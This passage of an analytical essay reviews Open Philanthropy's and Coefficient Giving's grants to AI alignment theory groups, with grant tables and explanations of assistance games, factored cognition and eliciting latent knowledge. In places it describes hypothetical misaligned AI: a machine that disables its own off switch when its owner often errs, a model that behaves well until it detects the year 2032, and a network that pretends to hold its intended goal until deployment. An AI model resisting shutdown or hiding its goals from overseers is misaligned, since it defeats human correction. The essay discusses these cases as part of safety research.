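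Muehlhauser agreed with part of MIRI's new strategy. He thought people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone should make their arguments "loudly and repeatedly", because the biggest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he also thought most of the concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples included government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the safety policies of AI companies. A funder with this view might support some public campaigning and still prefer to give most of its money to quieter groups, but this does not show that Open Philanthropy rejected MIRI's strategy.

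The other possibility is that Good Ventures would not have paid. In 2024 it decided to stop funding several smaller areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the same rationalist community as MIRI, linked this decision to a wider change in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around the middle of 2023 or early 2024. As a result, he said, Open Philanthropy could fund only projects that were obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because its staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

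Moskovitz confirmed part of this in comments on the EA Forum. He objected to what he called the "decoupling norms" of rationalists, their habit of considering an idea separately from its associations and consequences. He thought these norms allowed for things he disapproved of. He wrote that he could not control which norms the effective altruism community adopted, but "I can control whether I fuel it." He also stressed that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him.

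Moskovitz did not mention MIRI there, but MIRI had spent roughly 2006 to 2012 trying to build the rationalist community, among others, so anyone who wanted to keep away from that community would have had an obvious reason not to fund it. However, his objections could have affected MIRI only in the later period, and they would not have prevented Open Philanthropy from recommending MIRI to other donors. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that his team regularly found other funders for policy work that Good Ventures did not want to support.

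Good Ventures later relaxed some of its limits. In October 2025, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on whether AI systems deserve moral concern. He said it would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas, case by case. None of these categories plainly included MIRI, so the announcement is weak evidence that anything had changed for MIRI.

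### The 2025 fundraiser and the gift

MIRI launched its first fundraiser in six years in late 2025. By then, it said technical research had been its main focus only until about 2022. Its best-known recent product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list but earned far less than MIRI spent producing and promoting it. MIRI now had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team, which had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

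The campaign fell short of its $6 million target but did well by MIRI's standards. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, three times as much as in the 2019 campaign, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. More than two thirds of the donors' money arrived in the last week of the year. Of roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they provided 62 percent of the individual donations. This partly answered MIRI's question about its old supporters, many of whom were willing to fund the new work.

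Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and soon after Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced the gifts in June in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The gifts and the campaign together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

Moskovitz's gift was larger than any of the four grants Open Philanthropy had recommended, and more than two thirds of their combined value. In late 2025, MIRI's middle estimate for its 2026 budget was $8 million. The gift would pay for 15 months at that rate.

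Nothing public shows that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had any part in the 2026 gift. MIRI credited the money to Moskovitz by name and mentioned neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune had also paid for most of the earlier grants, but Open Philanthropy had chosen the recipient and the amount. Its staff may have advised him privately in 2026, but without evidence of this, the gift should count as his own decision and not as a fifth grant from the organisation.

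Moskovitz does not appear to have given a public reason for the gift, and MIRI did not give one either. The gift makes it less convincing that he had been keeping his money away from MIRI because of its ties to the rationalist community. If he had been, he had either changed his mind by early 2026 or made an exception. The book may have impressed him, or he may have become more worried about AI, but these are guesses.

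Moskovitz was probably not paying for mathematics. For 2026, MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which was now largely work on governance. Demski, Garrabrant and their colleagues had left about a year and a half before his gift.

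## Grants to other theory-leaning groups: CHAI, Ought and ARC

Open Philanthropy supported three other groups whose alignment work was at least partly theoretical. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, received its first grant in August 2016, the same month as MIRI. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people and machines could reason together, received its first in 2018, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received its first in 2022.

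### Assistance games

CHAI's best-known idea is the assistance game. Programmers usually give a machine a goal, which the machine then pursues even if they left out something important. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does.

Formally, both players try to maximise the same expected reward R(s, a, b, θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the person's action, b is the machine's action, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. If the person makes coffee every morning, the machine should conclude that the person likes coffee and start making it for them, rather than wanting coffee itself.

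A machine of this kind can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30 percent chance of losing 20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it describes the plan first and leaves the switch within reach, a well-informed owner will stop the plan only when it is bad, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This machine therefore gains by allowing its own shutdown, whereas MIRI's work on utility indifference had looked for a machine that gains nothing by preventing it.

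The result depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, which is still more than 1. If the owner is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the machine should disable the switch. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if it is mistaken. It could become wrongly certain if it never considered the owner's real goal as a possibility.

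Inferring what people want from what they do is also hard. A chess player who puts her queen in danger may want to lose, or may not have noticed the threat. To tell which, a machine needs some model of how people make mistakes. According to Wikipedia's article *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, CHAI has concentrated on this kind of inference, known as inverse reinforcement learning, and also modelled machines that can override their own off switch.

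Assistance games are mathematical theory, but researchers can also run experiments in which they train a system to play one and see whether it learns what the person wants. CHAI did both theoretical and experimental work, and several of the grants below paid for engineers and computers.

### The grants to CHAI

CHAI's founding grant was $5,555,550 over five years. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the centre, and seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan were to take part. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* justifies the grant mostly as a way to build the field of AI safety. Open Philanthropy thought a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, let those already working on it spend more time on it, and help establish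 it as a normal part of AI research. It had also studied earlier philanthropy and had the impression that successful attempts to build a field very often included new academic centres.

The other main reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and it considered him a good communicator with a good reputation in the field. It listed possible research topics, including what an ideal system of values would look like and how to define goals that use vague terms such as "health". It did not assess any of Russell's results or state any reservations about the research.

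Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had some money from other sources, such as $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied for a government grant of $7–10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because such grants were very competitive and it knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon.

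Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one relevant technical adviser would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. This is a fairly modest test for a grant of $1.1 million a year, and it measures CHAI's growth and reputation more than whether its research had made AI safer.

Many of the later grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that provides services to university researchers:

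| Award date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI, to start the centre (five years) | $5,555,550 | Open Philanthropy staff |
| July 2017 | BERI, for contractors and staff to assist CHAI | $403,890 | Daniel Dewey |
| January 2019 | BERI, for machine learning engineers | $250,000 | Daniel Dewey |
| November 2019 | CHAI, for students and postdoctoral researchers (two years) | $200,000 | Daniel Dewey |
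| November 2019 | BERI, for engineers and other work with CHAI (two years) | $705,000 | Daniel Dewey |
| January 2021 | CHAI, to renew the 2016 grant (five years) | $11,955,246 | Nick Beckstead |
| February 2022 | BERI, for a computing cluster | $1,126,160 | Open Philanthropy staff |
| After February 2022 | BERI, for interns at CHAI (two years) | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy staff |
| **Total** | | **$20,695,846** | |

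The grants to BERI had practical purposes. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on support services. BERI had already helped CHAI with its website and events, and might later hire engineers or illustrators. Dewey recommended the first funding for engineers after professors and students convinced Open Philanthropy that having engineers could help CHAI make more progress. The cluster grant also covered a part-time administrator, and the last grant paid for stipends, software and computing, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

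The 2021 renewal more than doubled CHAI's yearly support, to $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy explained only that the money and the longer commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. It did not report how the 2016 forecast had turned out, and when it updated the grant amount in April 2024, it did not give the earlier figure. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* confirms the January date and the amount.

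Two other grants helped CHAI less directly, so the table leaves them out. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* lists $1,443,540 over three years for computers that CHAI would share with Jacob Steinhardt's lab. Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* lists $17,000 to publicise Russell's book about controlling AI.

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants to Berkeley showed no award to CHAI by name after the renewal. This doesn't show that support had stopped, because the renewal's five years had not yet run out. Open Philanthropy had also begun funding individual laboratories at Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* lists a $775,000 gift from February 2025 for Anca Dragan's laboratory, which studies how AI systems can work with people. Dragan was one of CHAI's original professors.

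### Factored cognition

Factored cognition, Ought's main research topic, means splitting a hard question into parts small enough for someone to answer, or check, without understanding the whole. Suppose an official has to decide whether a 300-page report shows that a bridge is safe. The official could ask four smaller questions, such as whether the measurements are reliable and whether the design allows for floods. Four other people each split one of these into four more. After five rounds there are 4⁵ = 1,024 small questions, such as whether the sum on page 212 is correct. People then combine the answers one round at a time, in reverse order, and at each step somebody only has to judge whether four answers support a conclusion.

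For AI safety, the goal is to supervise machines that are better than people at a task. In a method called amplification, people first train a machine to answer the smallest questions as they would. A person working with several copies of this machine can answer slightly harder questions. People then train a second machine to imitate the person working with the copies, and repeat the process. If this works, the machines learn to answer increasingly hard questions, and people never have to judge a step that is too difficult for people to judge. Christiano proposed amplification, which is a version of what Dewey called learning to reason from humans.

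Mistakes can accumulate quickly. If each of the 1,024 small answers has a 99 percent chance of being right, and one wrong answer spoils the conclusion, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.00003. If three people answer each question independently and the majority decides, each answer is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, and the chance that all are right rises to about 74 percent. But majority voting fails if people tend to make the same mistakes.

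Some questions may also be impossible to split. People who each read one page of the report will not notice that page 10 contradicts page 200, unless somebody higher up thinks to ask. Researchers studying factored cognition cannot determine how often this happens by mathematics alone, so they need to run experiments with real people and real questions.

### The grants to Ought

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford, founded Ought to use machine learning to help people think. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a $525,000 grant to Ought for general support, with Dewey as the investigator. Christiano made a separate grant at about the same time. Together, the grants would pay for up to three new staff and support Ought for one to three years.

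Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives a short case for the grant. Open Philanthropy considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected. Christiano was excited by Ought's plans, and Open Philanthropy wrote that "we trust his judgement". It also thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust. It mentioned minor signs that Ought was well run, including its link with a Stanford professor, its place in a start-up programme, and the prototypes Stuhlmüller had already tested.

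Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers from Ought and would have treated them as a bonus, though Lewis had counted a short publication list against MIRI. Ought planned to publish its results and code online, and to write for journals only when this was clearly worth the effort.

Ought was only partly a theory group. It planned to begin with conceptual research and prototypes and to become more empirical and practical over time. Its likely hires were a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and one more researcher.

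Dewey and another technical adviser were to check on Ought every year. Dewey expected to lean strongly towards renewing or increasing the grant if Open Philanthropy and its advisers found Ought's progress impressive. In November 2019 he was the investigator for a further grant of $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy gave only one reason for it, the relevance of factored cognition to alignment, and did not say what progress Ought had made.

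The Committee for Effective Altruism Support added $1,593,333 in January 2020, a month before its last grant to MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Open Philanthropy repeated its standard statement that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,333,333, $260,000 less. Ben Delo's planned contribution caused a similar gap in MIRI's grant and may have caused this one too, but Good Ventures does not explain the difference. The three grants total $3,118,333.

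### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC's first major research problem was eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its normal output doesn't reveal it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a system that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may correctly predict a normal picture even though it has somehow represented that a robbery is under way.

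An obvious solution, training a second program (a reporter) to answer questions about the information in the first, doesn't guarantee that the answers will reflect that information. Suppose people train the reporter on 10,000 cases in which they can check for themselves whether the money is still in the vault. One possible reporter translates the first program's information into plain language. Another predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. Both get all 10,000 cases right, so training doesn't favor the reporter that translates. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and people can't provide the correct answer for those cases.

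The Alignment Research Center's *Donate to the ARC Theory project* describes the aim of training systems to translate their beliefs directly, without working out what a person wants to hear. The writer who visited ARC thought the problem made sense as philosophy but found it hard to turn into experiments on existing systems. The same could be said of much of MIRI's work, though ARC's problem starts with an already trained network.

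### Explaining a neural network

ARC later took on the more general task of developing a mathematical theory of why a neural network behaves as it does. Researchers usually find out how often a network fails by running it many times. ARC wants to estimate this from the network's internal workings, without assuming that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. It calls such estimates mechanistic.

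The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses prime factors to explain the difference. A number's score is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So the score is +1 for 10 (2 × 5) and −1 for 12 (2 × 2 × 3). The problem is to find the average score for all the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

Suppose someone picks 1,000 of these numbers at random, and 530 score +1 and 470 score −1. The ordinary estimate of the average is 60/1,000 = 0.06, which assumes that the other numbers resemble the sample. A mechanistic estimate starts from the argument that even and odd should be about equally common, so the average should be near zero, and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The sample therefore fixes only the 1,000 scores in it, and the expected total for the rest stays at zero. The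 new estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. Mathematicians have proved that even and odd do become equally common in the long run, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

A mechanistic estimate can also go badly wrong if one of its assumptions is false. ARC answers that any such failure has a reason, which someone can find and add to the argument. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling when averaged over networks with random settings.

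Such a method would be most useful for rare disasters. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so ordinary testing would need about a billion billion trials to find one case. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could measure each separately, with about three million trials apiece, and multiply the results. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, discussed a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of normal testing before then would reveal the problem. ARC's theoretical work has also included experiments, in which Hilton's team tested estimation methods on small language models with one to four layers.

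ARC hopes eventually to watch a network as it trains, record each new structure that forms, and use these records to estimate how often the finished system would cause a catastrophe. Developers could then train the system to lower that estimate. ARC wants to watch training because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled until nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a finished network's workings could be scrambled in the same way, inspecting it after training might be hopeless.

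Most of this plan is unfinished. ARC has a method that beats sampling for a simple type of network with random settings, but it admits that it doesn't fully understand any substantial example of structure in a trained network. It has also spent little time on what AI systems should be aligned to. A reader of Christiano's 2026 essay on ARC argued that this is the main difficulty, because even a complete account of a network's computation would not reveal which of its effects people would find acceptable.

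ARC's theory is closer to agent foundations than anything at CHAI or Ought. To make its estimates, ARC has to deal with logical uncertainty, and it treats probabilities as the bets of a clever gambler with limited computing power. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers struggled to connect logical uncertainty with safety. ARC has since found a possible connection but has not yet shown that the connection helps with real systems.

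ARC's work also resembles Dewey's suggestion to try MIRI's theory on AlphaGo. When readers asked about chess programs, Christiano (2026) replied in *Returning to ARC* that a good explanation should predict how often a program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take.

Christiano, who had just returned as ARC's executive director, wrote that its plan rests on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be right, is that everything a network does has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally find for surprising patterns. If simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, for example, someone eventually works out why. The second bet, which he gives less than an even chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he sees about a 10 percent chance that ARC will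 reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

Dewey's 10 percent for MIRI's theory sounds similar, but Dewey assumed that the theory had already matured, while Christiano allowed for the possibility that ARC's never will. Christiano's estimate is therefore more optimistic, but it is also his opinion of his own project. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent, which is a typical argument for hits-based giving.

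### The grants to ARC

Open Philanthropy made two general-support grants to ARC in 2022, $265,000 in March and $1,250,000 in November, the latter over two years. For the first, it described ARC's aim as developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt immediately and that would still work for future systems. Its description for the second was almost the same. It named no investigator for either grant and stated no reservations or conditions for renewal.

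Both grants were general support, so ARC could have spent the money on theory or on its team that tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities, which later became the independent evaluator METR. The grants also came well before the matching sampling principle, so they are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thinks of ARC's present research.

These were still the only two grants to ARC in Open Philanthropy's list in November 2025. They total $1,515,000, about a tenth of what MIRI received in general support.

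### The sums and the published reasoning

The table sets the support for the three groups beside MIRI's. The yearly averages run from the first award to the end of the last stated term:

| Grantee | Total | Awards | Period covered | Average per year | Longest published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $14.6 million | 2016–2020 | About 5½ years | $2.7 million | Long essay, with nine expert reviews |
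| CHAI, direct grants | $17.7 million | 2016–2021 | About 9½ years | $1.9 million | Page less than a quarter as long as MIRI's |
| CHAI, including BERI | $20.7 million | 2016–2022 or later | About 9½ years | $2.2 million | As above |
| Ought | $3.1 million | 2018–2020 | At least 3½ years | At most $0.9 million | Page with a short case and plans for follow-up |
| ARC | $1.5 million | 2022 | About 2½ years | $0.6 million | Three sentences |

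MIRI received more per year than CHAI, Ought or ARC, and only CHAI received more in total. MIRI's support peaked at $4.4 million a year in 2020 and 2021, almost twice what CHAI received annually under its renewal. Ought and ARC together received less than a third of MIRI's total. Up to 2022, Open Philanthropy had therefore not moved large sums from MIRI to other theorists, apart from those at CHAI. Ought's last known grant came a month before MIRI's, so MIRI was not the only theory-leaning grantee whose support ended after the committee's 2020 awards.

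Open Philanthropy scrutinized MIRI far more publicly than CHAI, Ought or ARC. It published no comparable review of the other three groups' papers, and mentioned none on their grant pages. The difference was greatest in August 2016, when it wrote more than four times as much about $500,000 for MIRI as about $5.6 million for CHAI. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to assess. CHAI did not yet exist, so it had no papers to review, but Russell and his colleagues had written many.

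That excuse no longer applied in 2021. CHAI had been working for more than four years when Open Philanthropy renewed its support with almost $12 million and published a four-sentence explanation. By then, Open Philanthropy no longer published long write-ups by default, even for MIRI. Staff may have studied CHAI's research closely without publishing anything about it. But the lack of public criticism of CHAI, Ought and ARC isn't evidence that their work would have done better than MIRI's with the same reviewers.

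### Resolution

In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a much larger grant for theory, to a nonprofit first called Sequent and then Resolution. That June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had formed the nonprofit with Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the grant as $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full sum is about 11 times MIRI's general support from 2016 to 2020.

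Resolution also describes its research as a mixture of theoretical and experimental bets, any of which could fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, it wants to be confident that things will go well, and it doubts that the AI companies' experiments can provide that confidence. It also expects AI to do much of the work, and argues that theory is well suited to this because researchers have more ways to tell whether a result is correct. For example, a computer can check a proof, while a better score on a safety test may only mean that a model has learned to pass the test.

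The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. That may be enough time to carefully investigate people the funder already knows, but it leaves little time for outside experts to read papers, as they did for MIRI. Coefficient Giving will at first be Resolution's only funder, whereas Open Philanthropy had usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs. Resolution will pass part of the money on to other groups, so it could fund theorists whom Coefficient Giving doesn't support directly.

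### Ties between the funder and the grantees

Christiano connects Open Philanthropy with MIRI, Ought and ARC. In 2016 he helped review MIRI's papers, although he had worked with MIRI before, and he was the most optimistic of the technical advisers. In 2018, while still an adviser, he gave his own money to Ought and influenced Open Philanthropy's decision to support it. In 2022 Open Philanthropy was funding ARC, which he had founded.

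Open Philanthropy disclosed the first two ties on the relevant grant pages. Its short write-ups about ARC mention neither Christiano nor his earlier role as an adviser. The connection can be found in Open Philanthropy's older pages, but without a named investigator or a fuller explanation, outsiders can't tell whether he was still advising it in 2022 or how it handled the tie.

The record gives little support for the suspicion that Christiano used his role as an adviser to steer money away from MIRI. He was developing a rival approach that Dewey considered more promising, but he was also the adviser most favorable to MIRI. His influence on the Ought grant is clearer. Ought was working on his idea, and his enthusiasm was one of four stated reasons for the grant. Future support also depended partly on whether Open Philanthropy's advisers, including Christiano, found Ought's progress impressive.

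Steinhardt, another of the 2016 advisers, later ran the Berkeley laboratory that shared a computing cluster with CHAI. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,587,634 over three years for the laboratory's computers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. Other Berkeley researchers could also use the computers, but the money went to Steinhardt's laboratory rather than to CHAI.

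## Theory in open calls for proposals, and what set the funded groups apart

Open Philanthropy usually chose its theory grantees one at a time, but in 2021 and 2025 it also published open calls for technical alignment research. It had to describe the research it wanted before it knew who would apply, so the calls show what it thought of different kinds of theory, separately from what it thought of the researchers.

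### The 2021 call

In late 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for "projects working with deep learning systems" and offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years. It did not plan to renew the grants, though it might invite the best researchers to apply for more funding. A proposal had to fit one of four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), or making AI systems truthful and honest.

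None of the four was mainly theoretical. A researcher could have applied for money to define honesty more precisely, but only if the definition would help machine learning research. A proposal on decision theory or logical uncertainty did not clearly fit any of them. MIRI as a whole also needed far more than $1 million.

The worries behind the call were closer to MIRI's. Beckstead, who had investigated the 2017 grant to MIRI, and his colleague Asya Bergal described a system that learns the wrong goal and behaves well during training so that people will deploy it. MIRI researchers had helped describe a similar danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019. Open Philanthropy wanted people to study such dangers in neural networks rather than in ideal reasoners.

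The call led to $16.6 million in grants. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, all but one at universities or similar academic institutes. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks, and one worked outside these four directions. The list doesn't include project titles, so some of the work may have been theoretical.

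Applications closed on 10 January 2022, shortly before MIRI's last grant ran out. Open Philanthropy could still make grants outside the call, and in March it made its first grant to ARC that way.

### The 2025 call

The second call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), was much larger. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. The call listed 21 research areas, with eight marked as favourites and three subject to a "high bar". It encouraged applicants who could work in other areas to avoid those three.

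This call had more room for theory. Open Philanthropy pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of well-tested theories, not just trial and error. It thought that making AI systems safe when they far exceed human level would take fundamental research into how such systems behave. MIRI had long argued something similar, but Open Philanthropy required projects to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them.

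The detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), includes these theoretical or conceptual topics (the initials stand for "technical AI safety" and "request for proposals"):

| Topic | Priority | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehavior from a model's internal workings | Favourite, for people with strong theoretical backgrounds | Preferably, cases where researchers can check the estimate by brute force |
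| Inductive biases of training | Ordinary | Realistic assumptions, and evidence that real networks don't commonly violate the theory |
| Arguments about AI risk and research agendas | High bar | Deep knowledge of the existing debate and a record of clear writing |
| The nature of agency and intelligence | High bar | A strong record in philosophically difficult subjects, and preferably a link to experiments |
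| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar | A specific danger to address, and a strong case that the main problems are solvable |

The favourite topic came from ARC's work on low probability estimation. Suppose a model writes a forbidden word whenever that word scores higher than every alternative. In 10,000 tests the word always loses, by an average of 10 points with a standard deviation of 2. Researchers can still estimate how often it would win. If the margins follow a bell curve, it will win about once in 3.5 million cases, when its result is at least five standard deviations better than average. The estimate could be badly wrong if the real margins don't follow a bell curve, so Open Philanthropy preferred to start with events just common enough for researchers to count directly.

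An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others when several fit the data equally well. One network might have the goal its designers intended, while another only pretends to have it until deployment. Both behave perfectly in training, so the training data doesn't determine which one developers will get. A theory might help, for example by showing that pretending takes extra computation and that training tends to avoid extra computation. Open Philanthropy generally preferred experiments for learning about present-day models, but it wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as what a model would do on every possible input.

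Agent foundations could only just qualify. Open Philanthropy wrote that it "may also be interested" in research on how to identify agents, or on which superintelligent minds would remain stable after reflecting on themselves. The second question is close to MIRI's problem of an agent that has to trust its successor. But Open Philanthropy warned that the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. It repeated this warning almost word for word about designing more transparent language models, so it was not singling out MIRI's kind of work.

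MIRI's abandoned search for a replacement for gradient descent would have fit the category of new approaches to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy preferred methods with some chance of matching the efficiency of current training, which MIRI had not expected its own method to do. It was also open to less efficient ideas, and offered to consider planning grants of three or six months, in which an applicant could develop a proposal and perhaps run a small pilot. A planning grant is a much cheaper way to explore an unusual idea than the three-year grant MIRI received in 2017.

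Demski, Garrabrant and their colleagues had left MIRI the year before and could have applied as independent researchers. There is no public record of whether they did. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a list of the applicants or a separate list of the resulting grants.

### Theoretical projects that received money

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson's research at the University of Texas, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*. The research concerns the overlap between AI safety and computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. The grant came a month after the main deadline of the 2025 call, but the entry does not link it to the call. In 2016 Soares had named Aaronson as the sort of researcher who might be excited by Garrabrant's results.

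Two smaller grants also had theoretical parts. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* describes $100,000 for Samet Oymak's "empirical and theoretical research" on controlling and supervising AI systems. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* lists $75,000 for a contest seeking ways to design or train AI systems to avoid the shutdown problem. Making systems accept shutdown was part of MIRI's original programme, so Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work on one of MIRI's questions, though with only about half a percent of what it had given MIRI.

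The amounts grew sharply in 2026. That September, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the organisation had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The $160 million for Resolution was its largest AI safety grant ever.

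Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that July. According to Hemmadi (2026), his Mathematical AI Safety Institute will develop methods to quantify the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

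Agent foundations may now receive some of this money indirectly. Resolution includes it among the areas it is excited about, and expects that researchers can apply some of the field's ideas to existing language models. Resolution has not promised to work on agent foundations, because its final choice of areas will depend on which research directors join.

Resolution also plans to prove results similar in form to some that reviewers criticized in 2016. It wants theorems showing that the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Like the theorems in *Inductive Coherence*, these may not specify how much is enough. Resolution expects to prove them only under simplifying assumptions about training, not for neural networks. But it intends to run experiments alongside the theory and bring practical training closer to those assumptions. MIRI did not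 attempt this with the reviewed papers on logical uncertainty.

Oehlsen explained the faster spending mainly by the chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years and the prospect of much more money from other donors. She did not present these grants as reflecting a new opinion of theory. Forecasts that transformative AI would arrive soon used to be a reason to doubt slow theoretical work, but Resolution hopes to use AI to speed that work up.

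Theorists can also apply to *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient Giving's staff have published a list of ideas they want to fund, but in *Build something important* they also welcome other proposals.

### Possible explanations for the difference

Of CHAI, Ought and ARC, Open Philanthropy supported only CHAI for longer than it supported MIRI. Its support for ARC was shorter but began as its support for MIRI ended. An explanation therefore has to cover both why CHAI's funding lasted and why Open Philanthropy funded ARC, and later Resolution, when it was no longer funding MIRI.

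A link to present-day machine learning best explains the later grants. Open Philanthropy stressed ARC's focus on techniques for existing systems and looked for something similar in both calls for proposals. But it made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, while MIRI was trying to replace the method behind deep learning. CHAI's assistance games are not specifically about neural networks either, though the centre also ran experiments.

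Academic standing is one possible explanation, and it fits CHAI, Aaronson, Tsimerman and nearly everyone named in the 2021 call. It can also save a funder time, because someone who can't judge a proof may still trust a person whose earlier proofs other mathematicians admire. But while Tsimerman's Fields Medal shows that he is an outstanding mathematician, it doesn't show that he knows which mathematics will make AI safer. The explanation also doesn't fit ARC and Ought, which both worked outside universities.

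Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI after MIRI began keeping most of its research private, and it renewed CHAI's grant without publishing an assessment of the centre's results. The idea that it mainly wanted results outsiders could judge does not explain these decisions, though it may explain what Open Philanthropy wanted by 2025, when it was asking theorists for claims that others could test.

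Agreement with the funder's advisers could explain the grants to Ought and ARC, which had ties to Christiano. MIRI is an exception, since Open Philanthropy kept funding it even though most of the advisers had doubts about it. If Open Philanthropy had favoured an adviser, it should also have given ARC more money, though ARC may not have asked for more.

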